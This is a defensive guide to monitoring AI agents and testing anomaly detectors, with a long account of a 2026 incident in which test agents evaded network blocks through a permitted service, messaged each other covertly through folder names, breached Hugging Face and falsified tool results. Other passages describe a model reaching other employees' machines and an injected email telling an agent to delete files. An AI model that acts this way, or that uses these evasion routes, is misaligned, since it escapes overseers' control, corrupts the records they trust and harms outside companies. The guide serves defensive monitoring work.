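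No outsider had attacked that model, but agents can also go wrong because somebody has planted an instruction. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) warn that when an agent uses tools over many steps, a small compromise can become a failure of the whole task. In either case, the defender has to examine the sequence of actions.

The best-documented case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

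### What an agent's record contains

The record of one task, often called a trajectory, lists the agent's actions in order. For security, each entry should include the tool and its arguments, the result, any files the agent opened, the network destination, the credential the agent used and any messages to other agents. Many agents also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning is worth saving if the supplier makes it available.

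Tool results need as much attention as tool calls. Zhang and colleagues, who argue for monitoring whole applications, give the example of an email search that returns a message containing an instruction to delete a project folder. They suggest checking results for unexpected fields, very long strings and wrong data types, such as a sentence in a field that should contain only "true" or "false". They would also record when an agent uses the output of one step as the input to another, because a planted instruction can spread that way.

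Messages between agents are harder to record, since agents may not use the official channel. In the July incident, they wrote to each other in the names of folders they created in a shared software store, so a log field reserved for messages would have stayed empty.

### Rules and tripwires

The simplest defence is a list of permitted destinations. If the coding agent needs only six servers, software can block connections to any others and raise an alarm at once.

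The rule fails when a permitted service forwards requests elsewhere. OpenAI had blocked its test agents from connecting directly to the internet, but they reached it through an internal service they were allowed to use. When this happens, the log of an agent's own connections might show only the permitted service. The retailer should therefore also apply the rule to traffic leaving its shared services.

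OpenAI has since said it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. A common kind of tripwire is a fake credential left where an intruder would look. No legitimate task needs it, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. The agents in the July incident searched for real credentials that people had exposed online, so a planted one might well have attracted them. False alarms should be rare, although a security scan that the retailer itself ordered could cause one.

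### Scoring how surprising each action is

Rules cover only what somebody thought of in advance. A sequence model instead learns from past records which actions usually follow which. The simplest version counts pairs. If the coding agent has read a code file 20,000 times and edited a file next on 10,000 of those occasions, the probability of that transition is 0.5. The surprise of an action is then:

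surprise = −log₂(probability of this action, given the previous one)

An action with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. The table compares two tasks that both begin when the agent opens a ticket. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Routine task | Probability | Surprise | Suspicious task | Probability | Surprise |
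|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a code file | 0.8 | 0.3 | Read a code file | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Edit a file | 0.5 | 1.0 | Read a credential file | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| Run the tests | 0.8 | 0.3 | Connect to a new outside address | 0.002 | 9.0 |
| Save the change | 0.5 | 1.0 | Edit a file | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | | **2.6** | **Total** | | **21.3** |

Equivalently, multiplying the probabilities shows that about one task in six starts with exactly the routine sequence, compared with one in 2.5 million for the suspicious one.

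Suppose the retailer changes its payment company, and a ticket asks the coding agent to connect the website to the new one. The agent reads a code file, reads the file with the new company's key, connects to the company's test server, which it has never contacted before, and edits a file. The total is again 21.3 bits, because the four actions are of the same kinds as before. An analyst could tell the two cases apart by reading the ticket, finding out who owns the address and asking who approved the change, but the transition probabilities include none of that information. If the agent did many such projects, the score would fall for both legitimate work and theft.

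The team should look for the highest total surprise in any four consecutive steps, because averaging it over a long task would hide a few suspicious steps, just as long inputs hid attacks from Google's averaging probe. But if the agent reads twenty code files between opening the credentials and making the connection, a model that only counts pairs of consecutive steps cannot link the two.

Models with a long memory can detect log entries that are abnormal for their place in a sequence. *From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) describes one from 2023 called LogGPT, which learns the normal order of log entries and flags those that don't fit. Its developers tested it on three public log datasets. Agents are probably harder to model than the programs that produced those logs, because an agent may do the same job in a different order each time.

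### Graphs of who contacts whom

A company that runs many agents can also draw a graph, with a point for each agent or server and a line between any two that have been in contact. The retailer's refund assistant would have lines to the payment company and the order database. If a line appeared between the coding agent and the order database, the team could check whether some project explained it.

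Graphs are most useful for finding agents that work together when they shouldn't. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined one such case, the July incident, with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that over 50 of them found the main message board and sent more than a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message there.

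About 20 messages per agent might not stand out when an agent downloads software all day. Monitoring software could instead draw a line between two agents whenever one reads something the other wrote. If 50 agents all read each other's messages, there would be 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 lines where there should be none. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

Without filtering, this graph would constantly raise false alarms, because two agents that install the same popular package touch the same file. The team would have to exclude files from known packages and keep the list of those packages up to date. Research offers little guidance on how well such graphs work. Xu and colleagues rate defences for single prompts as well established but describe work on the risks of interacting agents as largely exploratory.

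### What tests on ordinary logs show

Researchers have studied anomalies in the logs of ordinary software far more than abnormal actions by AI agents. For *LLM4Log*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) searched 14 software engineering conferences and journals, followed citations in both directions and then checked digital libraries. They found 145 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that apply language models to such logs, few of them from before 2023. About two thirds of the work was on anomaly detection or log parsing, which turns raw messages into structured fields.

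The review focuses on reliability, so the anomalies it covers are often software faults rather than attacks. The difficulties it lists also apply to security. Log formats change when developers update the software, labelled examples are scarce, and the most informative entries are often rare and hard to find among routine messages. Language models handle unfamiliar wording better than older methods do, but they are slower, cost more and sometimes invent explanations that mislead incident responders.

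In an August 2026 security study, Henshaw and Karmakar built a small test network with one monitored computer and one attacking computer, and used it to create 75 login scenarios. Some were normal, some were clearly anomalous, and 20 were borderline cases that they counted as anomalous. They compared three language models with two established tools. Wazuh applies fixed rules, and OpenSearch flags statistical departures from past behaviour.

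The best language model was Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta. The paper reports percentages, from which the counts below follow.

| Detector | Anomalous scenarios caught, of 51 | Borderline ones among them, of 20 | False alarms, of 24 normal scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 16 | 2 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 3 | 0 |

Llama has a large advantage on the borderline cases, which fixed rules and statistics handle worst. Accuracy is again a poor measure of performance, because flagging every scenario would have scored 68%. Llama scored 89.3%, Wazuh 52.0% and OpenSearch 49.3%.

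Two false alarms in 24 normal scenarios is a rate of about 8%, but with so few scenarios the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 27%. At the observed rate, a company with 10,000 harmless login sessions a day would get more than 800 false alarms. The language models were also given a description of each scenario and seven cues to consider, which made the task easier. In a live system, other software would first have to pick the relevant events out of the log and describe them.

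Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, often failed to answer in the required format. It gave a valid answer for only five of the 20 borderline scenarios and got all five right. Henshaw and Karmakar sensibly did not count the other 15 as "normal". A company that ignored invalid answers would have missed those 15 scenarios without knowing it, so software should send such cases to a person or ask the model again.

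### Monitoring whole trajectories

Far fewer tests have been published on the records of AI agents. After the incident with the split token and others like it, OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model and built a monitor that checks the trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the model may continue.

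To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It published no detection rate or false alarm rate. The replays were imperfect because the model didn't always misbehave in the same way the second time.

Some of the missed actions would worry many companies. In one, the model logged into its user's other machines and tried to reach other employees' machines, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access and is still tuning the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

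OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its staff found evidence that its agents might have carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The new monitor covered internal use of one model, while the attack came from agents in test runs.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack, and when

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and many had received impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat, and METR found that about 700 of them took part in attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems happened early on Saturday 11 July.

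Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security alerts, and that a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after the first leak. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

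OpenAI took longer, although it had earlier warnings. The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections | Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
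| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the shared software store | Responders found that agents had administrator access, closed the routes they knew of and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related requests | Staff stopped the test and linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The agents had gained administrator access on 26 June, so OpenAI took almost nine days to discover it. The alert on 19 July came eight days after the first leak from Hugging Face and six days after the agents had lost access there. It concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems. Staff linked this activity to the leak only because they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Without this exchange, each company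 might have continued to investigate only its own part of the incident.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. The failure to act is more instructive for anyone building detectors. The June alert was correct, and responders found the message board behind it during the same investigation. But hacking is expected in a hacking test, so the activity probably looked like normal work. OpenAI also acknowledges that the leaders handling the July response didn't know about the board or understand its significance, although colleagues had already seen it twice. OpenAI has found no evidence that the internet access its agents gained through Hugging Face in May was part of the July attack. Still, it connected its agents to the breach almost eight weeks after this kind of behaviour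 was first observed.

### Reading the records afterwards

Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. Security teams should have an open model that they can run on their own machines ready before an incident.

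METR had a harder job because it had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review as well as the message board. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One classifier found that at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, while looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. A company can't afford to do this for every agent it runs, so it would need a cheap first check, such as a surprise score, to choose which records to examine closely.

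The records were not fully reliable, as METR found falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The falsifications METR found were all small tests, but its classifier had missed several known cases, and more careful falsifications would be harder to spot. The agents' reasoning suggests that the falsifications were meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than human readers.

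This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, which says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. OpenAI supplied the transcripts that METR examined. The two reports may describe different attempts or different logs. METR notes that the agents had to prepare each falsification with actions that remained visible in the transcript. A monitor that reads the whole transcript therefore has a chance of catching the preparation, even if what follows is unreliable. Logs that the agent doesn't control would also help, as the payment company's records do for refunds.

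OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chains of thought and actions to training runs and tests of its most capable models, and it aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging something, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

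The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and it hasn't published the system's false alarm rate. METR's investigation did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards work. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach. The new rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the new monitor.

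## Testing a detector before relying on it

A retailer that buys a detector often knows only the seller's test results, which are usually better than the detector's results in live use.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) largely explains why companies rarely used machine learning to find attacks in network traffic, although researchers had worked on it for years. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples. A new attack may not resemble any of them, so researchers had turned to anomaly detection. Anomaly detection works only if the training data cover nearly everything normal that will ever happen, and network traffic varies too much for that.

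Errors also do more harm in security than in a shop's book recommendations, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous. Even when an alarm is correct, the analyst may learn only that something is unusual, not what it means. Researchers also had few realistic datasets to test on, because companies don't like to share recordings of their network traffic.

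### Ten common mistakes

A decade later, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined how well researchers were testing such systems. Arp, Quiring and colleagues went through ten years of papers from four leading security conferences and selected 30 that used machine learning prominently, on topics from malware to online scams. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for ten pitfalls, and a third helped settle disagreements. When in doubt, they decided in the paper's favour. The examples in the table are invented.

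| Pitfall | What it might look like at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The test messages come from a hacking forum instead of from customers |
| Inaccurate labels | Staff mark a refund claim as honest because nobody has complained yet |
| Data snooping | The detector learns from information that nobody would have had at the time |
| Spurious correlations | Every attack in the training data is in English, so the detector learns to flag English |
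| Biased parameter selection | The team picks the threshold that works best on the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody tries a simple keyword rule on the same messages |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The team reports accuracy, although 99.9% of messages are harmless |
| Base rate fallacy | A manager thinks a 1% false positive rate means that 99% of alarms are real |
| Lab-only evaluation | The detector has never run on live traffic |
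| Inappropriate threat model | Nobody considers that thieves might rewrite their messages to get past the detector |

Every paper had at least three of these pitfalls. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping 73%. More than half used unsuitable performance measures, tested only in the laboratory or neglected attacks on the detector itself. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems the reviewers found. The 30 papers weren't a random sample, so these percentages don't describe the whole field exactly, but the papers do come from its most selective conferences.

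Arp and colleagues also tested how much such mistakes matter. Researchers who collect Android apps can easily end up with harmless apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese stores. A malware classifier called DREBIN caught 96.4% of the malware in such a mixture, but only 84.6% when all the apps came from Google's store. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address of Google's store, so the classifier was partly learning to tell the stores apart. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a team that measured only accuracy might have missed the problem.

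Another experiment concerned Kitsune, a network attack detector made of 13 neural networks, which uses 115 features of each packet of data. The test data recorded a piece of malware called Mirai spreading between household devices. Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted packets caught 99.6%. It uses the quartiles of past counts, Q1 and Q3, which mark off the lowest and highest quarter, and flags any count outside this range:

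from Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

If the retailer's hourly message counts had quartiles of 90 and 130, the rule would flag any hour with fewer than 30 or more than 190 messages. The rule worked so well on Mirai because the recorded attack was conspicuous. A real intruder would probably cause a tiny share of the traffic, and the rule might then be useless. Arp and colleagues argue only that good results on such an easy test don't justify using 13 neural networks.

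A simple linear model also beat a neural network at finding vulnerable code. At the same false positive rate, it caught 96.3% of the vulnerable pieces, compared with 81.8% for the neural network, and it had one eighteenth as many parameters.

Correcting a mistake doesn't always ruin a method, though. Two systems that identify programmers by their style lost 48% of their accuracy when Arp and colleagues removed the unused code that many programmers had copied from one file to the next. After retraining without that code, the systems lost only 6% to 7%.

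### Training on the future

Data scientists often split the data at random into ten parts and test the model on each in turn, as in the earlier check for wrong labels. With malware, a random split leaks information about the future. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split will probably put at least one member of every family in the training data. In live use, the detector will have to catch programs from families that didn't exist when it was trained.

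*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. It tested DREBIN and another published classifier, MaMaDroid. The table shows the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| How the researchers split the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with all three years mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
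| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Some of the drop may be due to less training data, since a model trained only on 2014 is trained on fewer apps than one that uses nine tenths of all three years. But a detector in live use has the same limitation, because it can't be trained on future malware.

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test:

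1. Every training record must be older than every test record.
2. Harmless and malicious records must come from the same period. Otherwise, the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
3. The test data must contain a realistic share of attacks.

Breaking the third rule can hide a problem completely. MaMaDroid scored 0.96, even with the correct time order, when 90% of the apps in both training and test data were malware. But estimates of the real share of malware among Android apps range from only 6% to 18.8%.

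These mistakes can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. Of the three classifiers compared, MaMaDroid had the best published scores but performed worst in the realistic test. A deep learning model did best over the two years of that test, although DREBIN was ahead of it for the first few months.

Regular retraining helps, but the extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Most public datasets for testing jailbreak detectors lack the timestamps needed for a time-ordered split (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025), but the retailer's own logs have them.

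### Whether practice has improved

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) repeated the audit for security research that relies on language models, with three of the same researchers. It reviewed 72 papers published in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading conferences on security and software engineering, and looked for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

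The most common pitfall was not saying exactly which model the researchers had used. It affected 53 papers fully and nine partly, and none of them mentioned the problem. "GPT-4" can refer to several versions that behave differently, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment if a paper gives only that name.

Reviewers found clear evidence of leaked test data in 20 of the 72 papers, or 28%. They considered leakage likely in another 27, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. In the earlier audit, 73% of the papers had data snooping, a similar problem. The share with clear evidence may be lower only because leakage has become harder to prove, since suppliers rarely disclose what they trained a model on.

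Evertz and colleagues found that adding 20% of the test data to a model's training data raised its F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. But when they asked seven models to complete 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes from a well-known collection of vulnerable code, no model reproduced any of them. This suggests that some of the "likely" leaks may not be real, though it doesn't prove that the models had never seen the code.

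The audits used different lists of pitfalls and partly different conferences, so their numbers can't establish a trend, and they don't show that practice has improved much. All 72 papers had passed peer review, so a buyer can't rely on peer review to catch these pitfalls.

The newer audit covers work only through 2024. The 2026 studies described earlier follow some good testing practices but not others. Liu checked whether prompt-injection detectors had already seen the test attacks, but set the detectors' thresholds on the test data. Henshaw and Karmakar compared language models with simpler tools, as Arp and colleagues recommend, but created all 75 scenarios in their own laboratory.

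### Preparing a fair test

To test a detector for instructions hidden in receipts, the retailer could train it on receipts from January to June, choose the threshold using July's receipts, and test on those from August and September. The training labels must also be the ones staff had at the end of June. If a bank reported in August that a June claim was fraudulent, training on that report would give the detector information that wasn't available at the end of June. The team should wait for late fraud reports to arrive before labeling the test receipts. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped at 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts on new apps take about a year to settle.

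The team should use the August and September receipts only once. If it tries twenty versions of the detector on them and reports the best result, some of that result will be luck.

Next, the team should remove test attacks that are nearly identical to training attacks. Suppose 120 of 200 test attacks are near-copies, and the detector catches 118 of those but only 40 of the other 80. Its true positive rate is 79% overall but 50% on attacks it hasn't seen. All receipts from one account should also be kept together in either the training set or the test set, because thieves tend to reuse templates.

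A test set with a realistic share of attacks may have to be very large. If one receipt in 5,000 contains an attack, a test set with 40 attacks needs about 200,000 receipts. When staff can't label that many, the team can measure the true positive rate on a set of attacks and the false positive rate on a set of ordinary receipts, then calculate the precision from those two rates and the real share of attacks.

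The test should also compare the detector with a simple rule on the same receipts and at the same false positive rate. If a keyword rule catches 30 of 50 attacks and the detector catches 32, chance could easily explain the difference, and the rule takes less computing power.

To estimate how the detector will perform on a new kind of attack, the team can sort the known attacks into families, such as white text, fake system messages and instructions in other languages. It then trains the detector without one family, tests it on that family, and repeats this for each family. Suppose the detector catches 95%, 93%, 90%, 88% and 20% of the attacks in five families. The average is 77%, but the detector could do as badly on a new kind of attack as it did on the fifth family.

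### Testing in live traffic and against people who know the detector

A detector that passes every test on stored receipts can still fail in the live system because a log field is missing, a message is cut off or alerts go to a mailbox nobody reads. The retailer can check for such faults by planting known attacks in live traffic.

For example, staff could use ordinary-looking test accounts to upload receipts that contain a hidden instruction to refund one cent to a card the retailer owns. One manager keeps a secret list of the planted receipts, so that the manager can call off an investigation before anyone contacts the police and the team can remove the receipts from its statistics and later training data. The receipts should arrive at different times, including weekends, and the team should record how long a person takes to respond. If all the test accounts were opened on the same day or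 use the same network address, the detector may catch them for that reason and not because of the attack.

Planting attacks also partly makes up for not knowing how many real attacks a detector has missed, because the team knows how many it planted. But this only measures how well the detector finds the kinds of attack someone thought to plant.

The hardest test of a detector is to have skilled people who know how it works try to defeat it. Arp and colleagues recommend giving testers full knowledge of the system where possible. This follows an old principle of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. At the retailer, the testers would get the detector's code, its threshold and the score of every message they try. Because almost any detector will fail eventually, they should report how many attempts and hours it took to defeat it for the first time.

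Detection rates generally fall when attackers adapt, often by a lot, so if nobody has tested a detector against adaptive attackers, its detection rate against a determined thief is unknown. Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure benefits from trying repeatedly. If the detector catches 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The retailer should therefore also limit how often an account can try again after an alarm.

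### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the retailer plants 50 attacks and the detector catches them all. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the detector misses a share m of all attacks, the chance that it catches n independent attacks in a row is:

(1 − m)^n

With m at 5.8% and n at 50, this is 0.942^50, or about 5%. If the true miss rate were higher than 5.8%, a perfect result would happen less than one time in twenty. The miss rate is therefore at most 5.8%, with 95% confidence. For a perfect result, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, here 6%.

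| Planted attacks | Upper limit on the miss rate if the detector catches all | Upper limit if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. In Henshaw and Karmakar's test, the statistical tool OpenSearch raised no false alarms in 24 normal scenarios, but its actual false positive rate could have been as high as 11.7%. To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, the retailer needs about 30,000 harmless records with no alarms. With one false alarm it needs about 47,000 records, and with two, about 63,000.

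A good detector can easily fail such a test. If its true false positive rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted maximum, it has only a 22% chance of raising no alarms in 30,000 records. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. The team should therefore choose a larger sample and a permitted number of alarms before testing. If it keeps adding records until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

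These figures hold only if the cases are independent and resemble real ones. If the 50 planted attacks are rewordings of five templates, and the detector either catches every rewording of a template or misses them all, the test in effect has only five cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 5.8% to 45%. Likewise, 30,000 messages from 300 regular customers are weaker evidence about the false-alarm rate than 30,000 messages from different people. The test also gives no limit on the miss rate for a trick that wasn't among the planted attacks, however many there were.

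### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Evertz and colleagues tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 family on detecting hateful posts. The oldest caught 82% of them, a later one 41%, and GPT-4.1 62%. The version that caught 41% was right more often when it flagged a post, so it seems to have applied a stricter definition of hate. A retailer using a language model as a judge could see a similar change after an update, with no error message.

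Compressing a model to save memory can have a similar effect. In one set of tests, attacks to extract a secret from the open model CodeLlama succeeded 18% of the time on the full version and 70% on the most compressed one. For Llama 2, the success rate fell from 6% to 2%. Because these changes are hard to predict without testing, the retailer should record the exact version and compression level of every model it uses, and repeat the tests when either changes.

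The detector needs new tests when the assistant gets a new tool, even if the models stay the same. If the assistant can now change delivery addresses, a thief can redirect a parcel without asking for a refund, and none of the earlier planted attacks will have covered that. A tool that reads product reviews brings in text from strangers, which the detector may never have processed.

A change in users mainly affects false alarms. If the retailer starts selling in Poland, or opens its marketplace to business sellers, the old sample of harmless messages no longer resembles the traffic. The team should run the detector on the new users' messages for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and have staff check what it flags.

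Customers and attackers also change without warning, so the retailer should plant some attacks every month. Fifty are enough to notice a serious failure. If the miss rate rises from 2% to 20%, the average number of misses goes from one to ten. A rise from 2% to 5% would add only one or two misses, and the team would probably need to combine several months of results to notice it.

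## Setting alert thresholds and investigating alerts

Even a detector that did well in a fair test can bury its users in false alarms if attacks are rare enough.

### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a detector's precision from three numbers:

precision = (base rate × true positive rate) / (base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

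The numerator is the share of all records that are attacks and raise an alert. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but also raise an alert.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this rule to the search for break-ins in computer logs. A journal version, *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging a positive test. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 or lower for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

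Suppose the retailer has grown, and its assistant now receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. The detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests:

- Real alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Precision: 95 / 10,094 = 0.9%

At ten minutes each, one day's alerts take about 1,680 hours to investigate, which is a day's work for 210 people. For half the alerts to be real, the number of false ones must fall to 95, which requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,500. Catching more attacks would barely improve precision, which would still be only 1% at the current false positive rate if the detector caught all 100.

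### Adding a second check

A slower, more careful check, such as a large language model acting as judge, would be expensive to run on a million requests but not on 10,094 alerts. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones. About 186 alerts remain, 46% of them real, and they take 31 hours to investigate, but the share of attacks that reach an analyst falls from 95% to 85.5%.

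This result is optimistic because it assumes that the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's. The check's seller may well have measured the 1% on ordinary requests, but the requests that the first detector wrongly flags are unusual. Many will come from customers who paste in a scam email to ask whether it is genuine, and both checks can wrongly flag such text. If the second check keeps 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 2,085 alerts remain, of which 4% are real, and investigating them all takes almost 350 hours.

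Different checks can also miss the same attacks. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had one language model investigate alerts in five different ways. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 alerts that came from attacks. If each had kept the same miss rate but made mistakes independently of the others, all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts.

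The retailer should therefore measure how well the second check performs on alerts the first check raised. It should also give the second check different information, such as the account's payment history, instead of having another model read the same text.

### Choosing a threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to start from the hours available. If a team's analysts can spend a combined 30 hours a day on alerts, and each alert takes 10 minutes on average, they can investigate 180 a day. The team scores a few weeks of past traffic and finds the score that about 180 requests a day exceed. It should aim for somewhat fewer alerts than that, because alerts tend to come in bursts.

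Another way to choose a threshold is to compare costs. The table shows four thresholds for an invented detector, again with 100 attacks in a million requests. Each investigation costs $10 in staff time and stops the attack if there is one. The last two columns give the cost of investigations plus the losses from missed attacks.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Hours per day | Daily cost if a missed attack loses $200 | Daily cost if it loses $2,000 |
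|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,682 | $101,940 | $110,940 |
| Medium | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% | 180 | $14,800 | $50,800 |
| High | 60 | 120 | 33% | 30 | $9,800 | $81,800 |
| Very high | 40 | 20 | 67% | 10 | $12,600 | $120,600 |
| No detector | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | $20,000 | $200,000 |

If a missed attack costs the retailer $200, the high threshold is cheapest, and the low one costs five times as much as having no detector. If a missed attack costs $2,000, the medium threshold is cheapest, provided the retailer can spare 180 staff hours a day.

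The same reasoning gives a rule for a single request. Investigating is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is higher than:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A false alarm costs the retailer $10, and a miss costs $190, which is the $200 refund minus the $10 saved by not investigating. Investigating an alert is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that it is real is above 10 / 200, or 5%. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds 900 alerts, of which only 20 (2.2%) are real, so the retailer would lose money by investigating them. If the refund were $2,000, the minimum probability would be 0.5%, and investigating them would save money.

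When analysts don't have time to investigate every worthwhile alert, they should start with those that have the highest expected loss, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss it could cause. A 2% chance of losing $5,000 is an expected loss of $100, so it comes before a 30% chance of losing $200, which is an expected loss of $60. The loss from a missed attack is usually a guess, so the team should repeat the calculation with half and double that amount.

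### Turning scores into probabilities

A threshold based on hours requires only that the detector rank requests correctly, while one based on costs requires calibrated scores. Scores are calibrated if about 5% of the requests scored 5% are attacks, and likewise for every other score. ROC AUC doesn't measure calibration, because dividing every score by ten leaves the ROC AUC unchanged.

Many detectors learn from data in which about half the examples are attacks, so their scores are far too high for live traffic. The team can correct for this using odds. With attacks and harmless requests equally common, as in training, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is an attack. In live traffic, harmless requests outnumber attacks 9,999 to 1, so the odds become 9 to 9,999, a probability of only 0.09%. A request would need an original score of 99.8% to have a 5% chance of being an attack.

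This correction works only if the scores were right for the training data, and often they aren't. The team should also compare scores with the results of investigations. If analysts confirm 24 of 400 alerts that had corrected scores near 20%, the real share of attacks among those alerts is 6%. With enough results, software can fit a curve that converts each score into the share of real attacks seen at that score. The curve is least reliable where there are few confirmed attacks, and it becomes wrong when attackers find a kind of message that the detector scores too low.

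### Blocking, slowing down or only recording

The retailer can respond to a suspicious refund request without a person investigating it. Suppose it can delay the refund by a day and ask the customer to confirm it with a code. This costs $1 in annoyance and puts off half of all attackers. Refusing the refund stops every attack but costs $30 in complaints and lost custom if the customer was honest. With p as the calibrated probability of an attack and $200 at stake, the expected costs are:

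| Response | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Only record the request | $200 × p | Below 1% |
| Slow the customer down | $1 + $100 × p | 1% to 9% |
| Hold the refund and investigate | $10 | 9% to 67% |
| Block automatically | $30 × (1 − p) | Above 67% |

Investigating a request is now worth the cost only above a 9% probability of attack, up from 5%, because slowing customers down costs less for the less suspicious requests. If no one is available to investigate at night, and the only choices are to block a request or let it through, blocking costs less above 13%. For an action that could cost $50,000, such as sending out the customer database, that threshold falls to 0.06%.

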